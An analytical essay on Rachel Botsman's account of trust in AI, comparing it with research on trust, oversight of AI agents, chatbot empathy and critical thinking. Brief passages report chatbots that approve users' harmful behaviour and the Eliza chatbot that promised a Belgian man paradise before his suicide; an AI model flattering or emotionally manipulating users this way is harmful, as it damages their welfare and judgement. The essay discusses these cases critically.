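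People may not apply Botsman's test. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book that compares Americans' reactions to human and machine actions in imagined scenarios, reports that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This could be the mistake Botsman wants to correct. But judging machines by outcomes is sensible when people can see the outcomes and not the intentions, although it fails for the traveller who never learns what the other flights cost.

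Some people judge a machine separately from its maker. *She's not listening they are* (Hertog and Fetterolf, 2023) describes interviews with 16 young, childless American users of Alexa. Many were certain that Amazon was collecting their data, but they blamed the company and still found Alexa trustworthy enough to keep at home. They tended to call the assistant "she" when they spoke of it warmly and "it" when they spoke of it in connection with Amazon. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who know who made a machine won't necessarily judge it by its maker.

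### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers would say that the Alexa users were making a mistake. As Everett and colleagues summarise their view, genuine trust depends on whether the trusted party has good will or responds to commitments. A chair does neither, so people can rely on it to hold them up but can't trust it, and the same goes for AI. One critic calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense".

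Botsman's account survives this objection fairly well because she traces intentions back to human beings. A traveller relies on the chatbot and trusts, or doesn't trust, the people who run it. She should therefore be more careful with phrases such as "the intention of a bot". Everett and colleagues report concerns that describing AI as trustworthy may shift responsibility from developers to the systems. They add that people do treat AI as something they can trust, whatever philosophers decide. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

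The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects instead to aiming for trust in the first place. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she asks for "trustworthiness before trust". Trust is only the response, she says, and trustworthiness is what people have to judge. More trust would not have helped the hundreds of people Bernie Madoff conned out of billions of dollars over almost two decades, an example O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) give in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*.

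Botsman agrees with much of this, and often says that companies can't build trust but have to earn it. Still, she told Time that the alternative to reducing the need for trust was to "increase people's confidence in the unknown", which Madoff did very well while defrauding his investors. O'Neill and Bardrick also observe that many untrustworthy people and institutions have exploited knowing more than those who trusted them. Disclosure can narrow that gap in knowledge, which is a reason to want it even if it leaves less room for trust.

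### Botsman's traits beside the psychologists'

Everett and colleagues divide trust in AI into performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, which matches Botsman's competence and reliability almost exactly. Moral trust concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. The ethical part roughly covers what Botsman means by integrity and benevolence. Sincerity, or being genuine and authentic, is not a separate item on her list, though her idea of integrity includes honesty about motives. The reviewers think sincerity is increasingly important for chatbots, which have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements.

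The similarity is to be expected, since both draw on older research into trust between people. It suggests that Botsman's list summarizes the field reasonably well, but it doesn't support her ranking of integrity above the other traits. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. They conclude that researchers should ask "Trust which AI to do what?", which is close to Botsman's own rule.

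The main difference between the two accounts is that the psychologists mostly measure how people see the system, while Botsman wants people to judge the character of the company. Only one of the twelve questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list has a separate set of items on the developers' intentions, including "The developers are trustworthy". Researchers would need more questions of that kind to test Botsman's argument.

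An AI can serve its user's interests and still wrong other people, like the car that protects its passengers at pedestrians' expense, and the user may not mind. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI as unjust when they personally benefit from its unfair decision. They also cite a dice experiment in which people were more likely to cheat when they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm. A landlord whose software rejects good tenants on his behalf may prefer not to know how it works.

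## 2024 to 2026: trusting chatbots and AI agents

In *The vital role trust will play in the AI-powered future of work*, Botsman (2024) called trust in bots "autosapient trust" and no longer counted it as a kind of distributed trust. She described its arrival as probably the most significant trust shift so far. She wrote the essay for Fast Company, an American business magazine, with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, according to her LinkedIn post of the same title.

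The essay begins with three generations of Botsman's family. Her grandfather ran a clothes factory in the East End of London and knew all his employees. Botsman works with people in several time zones, many of whom she has never met. Her son, then almost 13, made virtual T-shirts in the online game Roblox and sold them for Robux, the game's currency. Botsman used AI for jobs such as summarising a long research paper, and felt in control of it. Her son let AI tools make decisions for him, and often trusted them more than he trusted his teachers.

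### Trust that passes through an agent

Botsman says that institutional trust flows upward, distributed trust flows sideways, and autosapient trust flows "through an AI agent", a program that can carry out a task in several steps and make choices along the way.

Booking a holiday flat shows the difference, though Botsman doesn't work through an example herself. On Airbnb, a traveller reads the reviews, looks at the host's profile and decides. If she asks an AI agent to book for her, she may see only the flat it picked. She still depends on the host and the reviewers, but she has left the agent to judge them.

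People used go-betweens long before AI. Botsman lists brokers and agents among the inventions of institutional trust, and a travel agent in 1980 also picked the hotel. But she told Masters of Scale that people now trust a thing the way they trust a person. In her view, a technology that decides or creates therefore also raises questions of character, and "that's the piece that worries me". Her example was the conflict she sees over copyright between AI companies' business models and the interests of artists and authors. But that is a complaint about the companies' character, so it doesn't show that people must now judge a program as they would a person.

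Her son's T-shirts are also an imperfect example of autosapient trust, because he sells them in a marketplace, which she classes as distributed trust. The two kinds probably overlap for most people, since an agent that books a flat still relies on other guests' reviews.

### Where the word comes from

Jeremy Heimans and Henry Timms used the word "autosapient" before Botsman did. In *Leading in a World Where AI Wields Power of Its Own* (2024), they applied it to AI systems that act without continuous supervision and make complex judgements in context. Stern Strategy Group dates the article to the January-February 2024 issue of Harvard Business Review, more than half a year before Botsman's essay. Heimans and Timms had earlier written about how online platforms changed the way people exercise power.

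The version of Botsman's essay that her speaker agency republished doesn't mention them, although one of its sentences closely follows one of theirs. She writes that "we're at the dawn of another major shift in how trust works", and their sentence has "power" in place of "trust". She later told Masters of Scale that the phrase was her "working title" and she wasn't sure it was right. She wanted to avoid the word "artificial" because she doesn't trust anything artificial.

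Heimans and Timms say autosapient systems have four characteristics. The systems are agentic, meaning they can carry out complex actions, and adaptive, meaning they learn. They are also amiable, because companies often design them to behave like friends, and arcane, because even their designers often can't explain a particular output. The last two help explain Botsman's worry about overtrust. A friendly manner encourages people to rely on a system, and the difficulty of explaining its outputs makes it hard for them to tell whether they should.

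Heimans and Timms also write in the article that many experts expect AI eventually to set its own intentions. Botsman's framework doesn't cover this possibility, because she traces a machine's intentions back to the people who made it. If a system could form aims that its makers never gave it, a user who knew all of the company's motives would still not know the system's aims.

"Sapient" means wise, which makes it an odd choice for someone who thinks people trust these systems too much.

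### Advice to employers

Botsman gives employers four recommendations. They should train people at every level to verify information before trusting it, and make it company policy to say where information comes from. They should build "creative confidence", so that staff in any role use AI to show an idea they could previously only describe. They should decide which parts of the organisation AI should drive and which should become more human. They should rethink how teams meet, in person and online, because a trusting workplace depends on rapport and shared experience.

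Botsman argues that skills and productivity used to set organisations apart, but that with AI, "empathy, critical thinking, and taste will feel scarcer and therefore valued more". Heimans and Timms made a similar prediction and advised leaders to seek a "return on humanity" from experiences such as a good conversation in a shop.

A scarce skill is valuable only if people want it, however. Good handwriting has become scarcer, for example, but few employers pay extra for it. Botsman's prediction depends on whether customers and employers will still want these qualities from a person when a machine offers a cheaper version. She also soon had reason to doubt that empathy would be scarce, because she came to think AI was good at part of it.

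There is some evidence that skill with people remains useful. Fortune (2025) describes research by Harvard's David Deming and colleagues, who found that people who coordinate AI agents well also tend to lead human teams well. Both jobs require setting clear expectations and asking good questions. General ability could also explain the link, since it would help with both.

### Pausing, then checking

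Botsman's advice to individuals starts with the trust pause, which means stopping to ask whether to trust someone or something, and for what. The idea already appears in her 2017 book, as Twomey noted in a review. Botsman told Masters of Scale that readers of older kinds of news had time to ask whether a source deserved their trust, whereas most entrepreneurs now work to remove anything that slows people down. Botsman has also trusted too quickly herself. After taking up running, she followed advice from influencers who didn't know whether she had slept or whether it was freezing in England, and she injured herself.

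A chatbot can ask about both. That makes its advice more useful, but it may also make people feel less need to pause, because the answer seems tailored to their situation.

In 2024 Botsman told Time that business leaders' hesitation over AI was good for trust because it made them think about how to trust the systems. She said she trusted AI for information, but not yet to make decisions about her health or money. This distinction is sensible, but the two are hard to separate. A man who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous is only asking for information, but he may decide not to see a doctor if the answer is reassuring.

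Many people don't observe this line. In *Trust*, an August 2026 magazine article from Wits University, Erna van Wyk writes that people turn to chatbots for advice in these high-stakes areas. The chatbots are cheap, always available and anonymous, and anonymity matters to anyone ashamed of a medical problem. According to studies, she adds, users mostly prefer agreeable chatbots for relationship advice, even when the chatbots approve of harmful behaviour. In 2024, Botsman hoped that developers would program AI to admit ignorance and send people to a human. A company that does so may lose some users if they prefer agreement.

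Her other rule is "verify, then trust", a reversal of the saying "trust, but verify". It is hard to reconcile with her view that transparency reduces the need for trust. By the same reasoning, someone who has verified a claim has little need to trust it, so the second half of the rule seems unnecessary.

The rule makes better sense if people verify one thing and trust another. Suppose an office manager has an agent that processes expense claims. She checks its first twenty against the receipts and finds them all correct. She no longer needs trust for those twenty, but she has a reason to trust the agent with the next two hundred. This is close to the "trust-but-verify" routines that Fortune recommends, in which managers set expectations for their agents and monitor the early results. This approach also fails predictably, because twenty correct taxi claims are little evidence of how the agent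 will handle a forged hotel bill, and an update may change how it works.

### How much people check

As programmers gain experience with AI agents, they approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic (2026) analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

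So they were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is neither "verify, then trust" nor blind trust. But the interruptions don't show how many mistakes the programmers missed. Programmers also have an advantage over most people who use agents, because they can run the code to see whether it works, while the traveller learns whether the agent chose a good flat only when she arrives.

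Questioning an AI system can help people use it well. Heimans and Timms describe a field study of AI in cancer diagnosis at a large hospital, where the doctors who used it successfully took time to question the assumptions behind its training. They also cite a Swedish trial in which doctors working with AI correctly diagnosed 20 per cent more cases of breast cancer than pairs of doctors working without it, and took less time. A hospital that waited to use the system until every doctor felt sure of it would have missed some of those cancers.

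The scheme Botsman would offer AI companies covers both too much trust and too little. She told Masters of Scale that she wouldn't start by helping companies win trust, because "too much trust is the problem". She would have them compare how much people trust a product for a particular use with how much it deserves that trust. If an AI reads X-rays well but doctors won't use it, the company has a design problem. If people rely on it for something it does badly, the company has to stop them, and Botsman considers this the danger zone. She worries less about a bad product that people don't trust, because fewer of them will use it.

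The scheme applies her rule of asking "to do what?" and doesn't leave all the checking to the user. Its weakness is that the company has to find its own danger zone and then turn away customers. Botsman sees this conflict, since she would also ask companies where their interests differ from those of their users and the people who supply their material. She calls these differences integrity issues and expects them to get worse if companies ignore them.

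### Empathy without feeling

By March 2025 Botsman had changed her mind about whether a machine could supply empathy. She told TED that she had "really wanted to believe that AI wasn't capable of empathy", but now thought it could do two parts of it. If she writes an anxious medical question, the AI can recognise her anxiety and reply suitably. She calls this cognitive empathy. She says AI lacks somatic empathy, the bodily response one person has when another starts to cry.

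She first saw this as a limitation, but later as a strength. Doctors, teachers and therapists often burn out because they absorb other people's distress, which an AI doesn't do. She suggested that AI could do some of the recognising and responding, leaving people more time for physical presence and care.

Her interviewer, Chris Duffy, had doubts. He imagined a doctor who walks in, recites that this must be very hard, pats the patient on the back and leaves. Botsman shared some of his concern. She said people who work closely with AI had begun to speak faster and more artificially, though this is only her impression. But she also said research showed that patients found AI more empathetic and felt heard.

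One well-known experiment partly supports her. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) collected 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who did not know who had written each reply rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with less than 5 per cent of the physicians'.

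The raters were not the patients, however, so the experiment doesn't show that patients felt heard. The physicians were also answering strangers on a forum and averaged about 50 words, while the chatbot averaged about 200. The result is good evidence that a chatbot can write a kinder message than a busy doctor does, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with a doctor in the room with the patient.

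Botsman's change of mind also creates a problem for her list of traits. She places empathy under character, but recognising a feeling and finding the right words is a skill, which good con artists also have. Cognitive empathy in an AI therefore belongs under competence. It may well make users feel that somebody cares about them, but it gives them no reason to think that the company does. Benevolence, in Botsman's active sense, avoids this confusion.

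Heimans and Timms give an example of warmth without care. In 2023 a young Belgian man killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot called Eliza, which had promised him that they would live together in paradise. The case doesn't establish what part the chatbot played in his death, but it shows that an affectionate message may have little to do with a person's welfare.

Botsman's hopes for medicine depend on how hospitals use the time AI saves, as well as on AI itself. If a chatbot saves a nurse an hour of writing to patients, the hospital can let her spend that hour at bedsides or give her more patients.

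### Loops that close at once

Botsman worries more about what ready-made empathy does to ordinary relationships. She describes trust between people as a loop. Duffy's father, a Midwesterner in New York, likes to ask strangers on the bus about the books they are reading. In Botsman's terms, he is a trust giver, and a stranger who answers is a trust receiver.

She described a more intimate version to Thought Economics. The interview is undated, but she mentions a new film with Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, which suggests 2025. In this version, one person takes an emotional risk by revealing something. The second person has to notice and "hold it", and the loop grows stronger if the second person offers something in return. Botsman said that AI tools are very good at imitating this because they provide empathy and validation immediately, and that people practise trust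 with one another too little and hand these exchanges over to their devices.

The speed matters because much of the value of the exchange comes from the risk. A man who tells a friend he is lonely doesn't know whether she will be kind, change the subject or tell others. If she responds well, he learns something about her. He doesn't learn this about a chatbot that sympathises with everyone. The chatbot also has no secret of its own to risk in return, although the man still takes a risk because the company may store what he types.

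Botsman gives no direct evidence that chatbots reduce trust between people. The research she mentions in the interview concerns children, who take fewer physical risks than before and, she says, trust themselves and others less. That could have happened without chatbots. Some conversations with AI also do not replace conversations with people. Someone who types out a shameful medical problem because nobody will know who he is might otherwise have told no one, and he might find it easier to tell a doctor afterwards. To test Botsman's worry, researchers would have to follow people over time and see whether those who confide in chatbots start confiding less in their friends.

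### An audit of one's own thinking

On 4 August 2025 Botsman asked her newsletter readers, "How is AI impacting your thinking?", and offered prompts for an "AI self-audit". Two weeks later she included "AI soup" among the topics of her monthly pinboard. She returned to AI and trust after the January 2026 World Economic Forum in *Five ideas from Davos worth your time* (Botsman, 2026), which offered paying subscribers "early thought signals" from the meeting rather than firm conclusions.

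A self-audit is an easy way to notice a habit, such as asking a chatbot to draft every email. It is less useful for detecting a loss of judgement, because the audit itself requires judgement.

There is some evidence to support Botsman's warning about too much trust. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used AI. Section (2025), a company that trains businesses to use AI, reports their finding that people who were more confident in an AI's output thought less critically about it. But the workers were reporting on themselves, and some may have been right to think less, for example when an AI was only correcting their spelling.

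Advait Sarkar, one of the study's authors, argues in a talk in Vienna, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), that many tools concentrate on getting a job done. He imagines others that would also help people think better, and doesn't conclude that people should avoid AI.

An experiment at MIT suggests that timing may matter. Goetz writes in *Is AI good or bad?* that researchers asked 54 people aged 18 to 39 to write essays with ChatGPT, with Google's search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the least engagement, and by the end its members often just copied and pasted. This result alone is not very surprising, since writing with a chatbot can take less effort.

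In *The value of the AI is not its ability to create product*, Rushkoff reports one of the researchers as saying that people who worked on a problem for a while before turning to AI showed more brain connections than people who worked entirely alone. These connections are brain regions being active together, which doesn't prove that anyone learned more, and only 18 people took part in the session that compared working alone first with using AI first. Still, working first is a practical form of trust pause, because someone who has already drafted an answer can compare it with the chatbot's.
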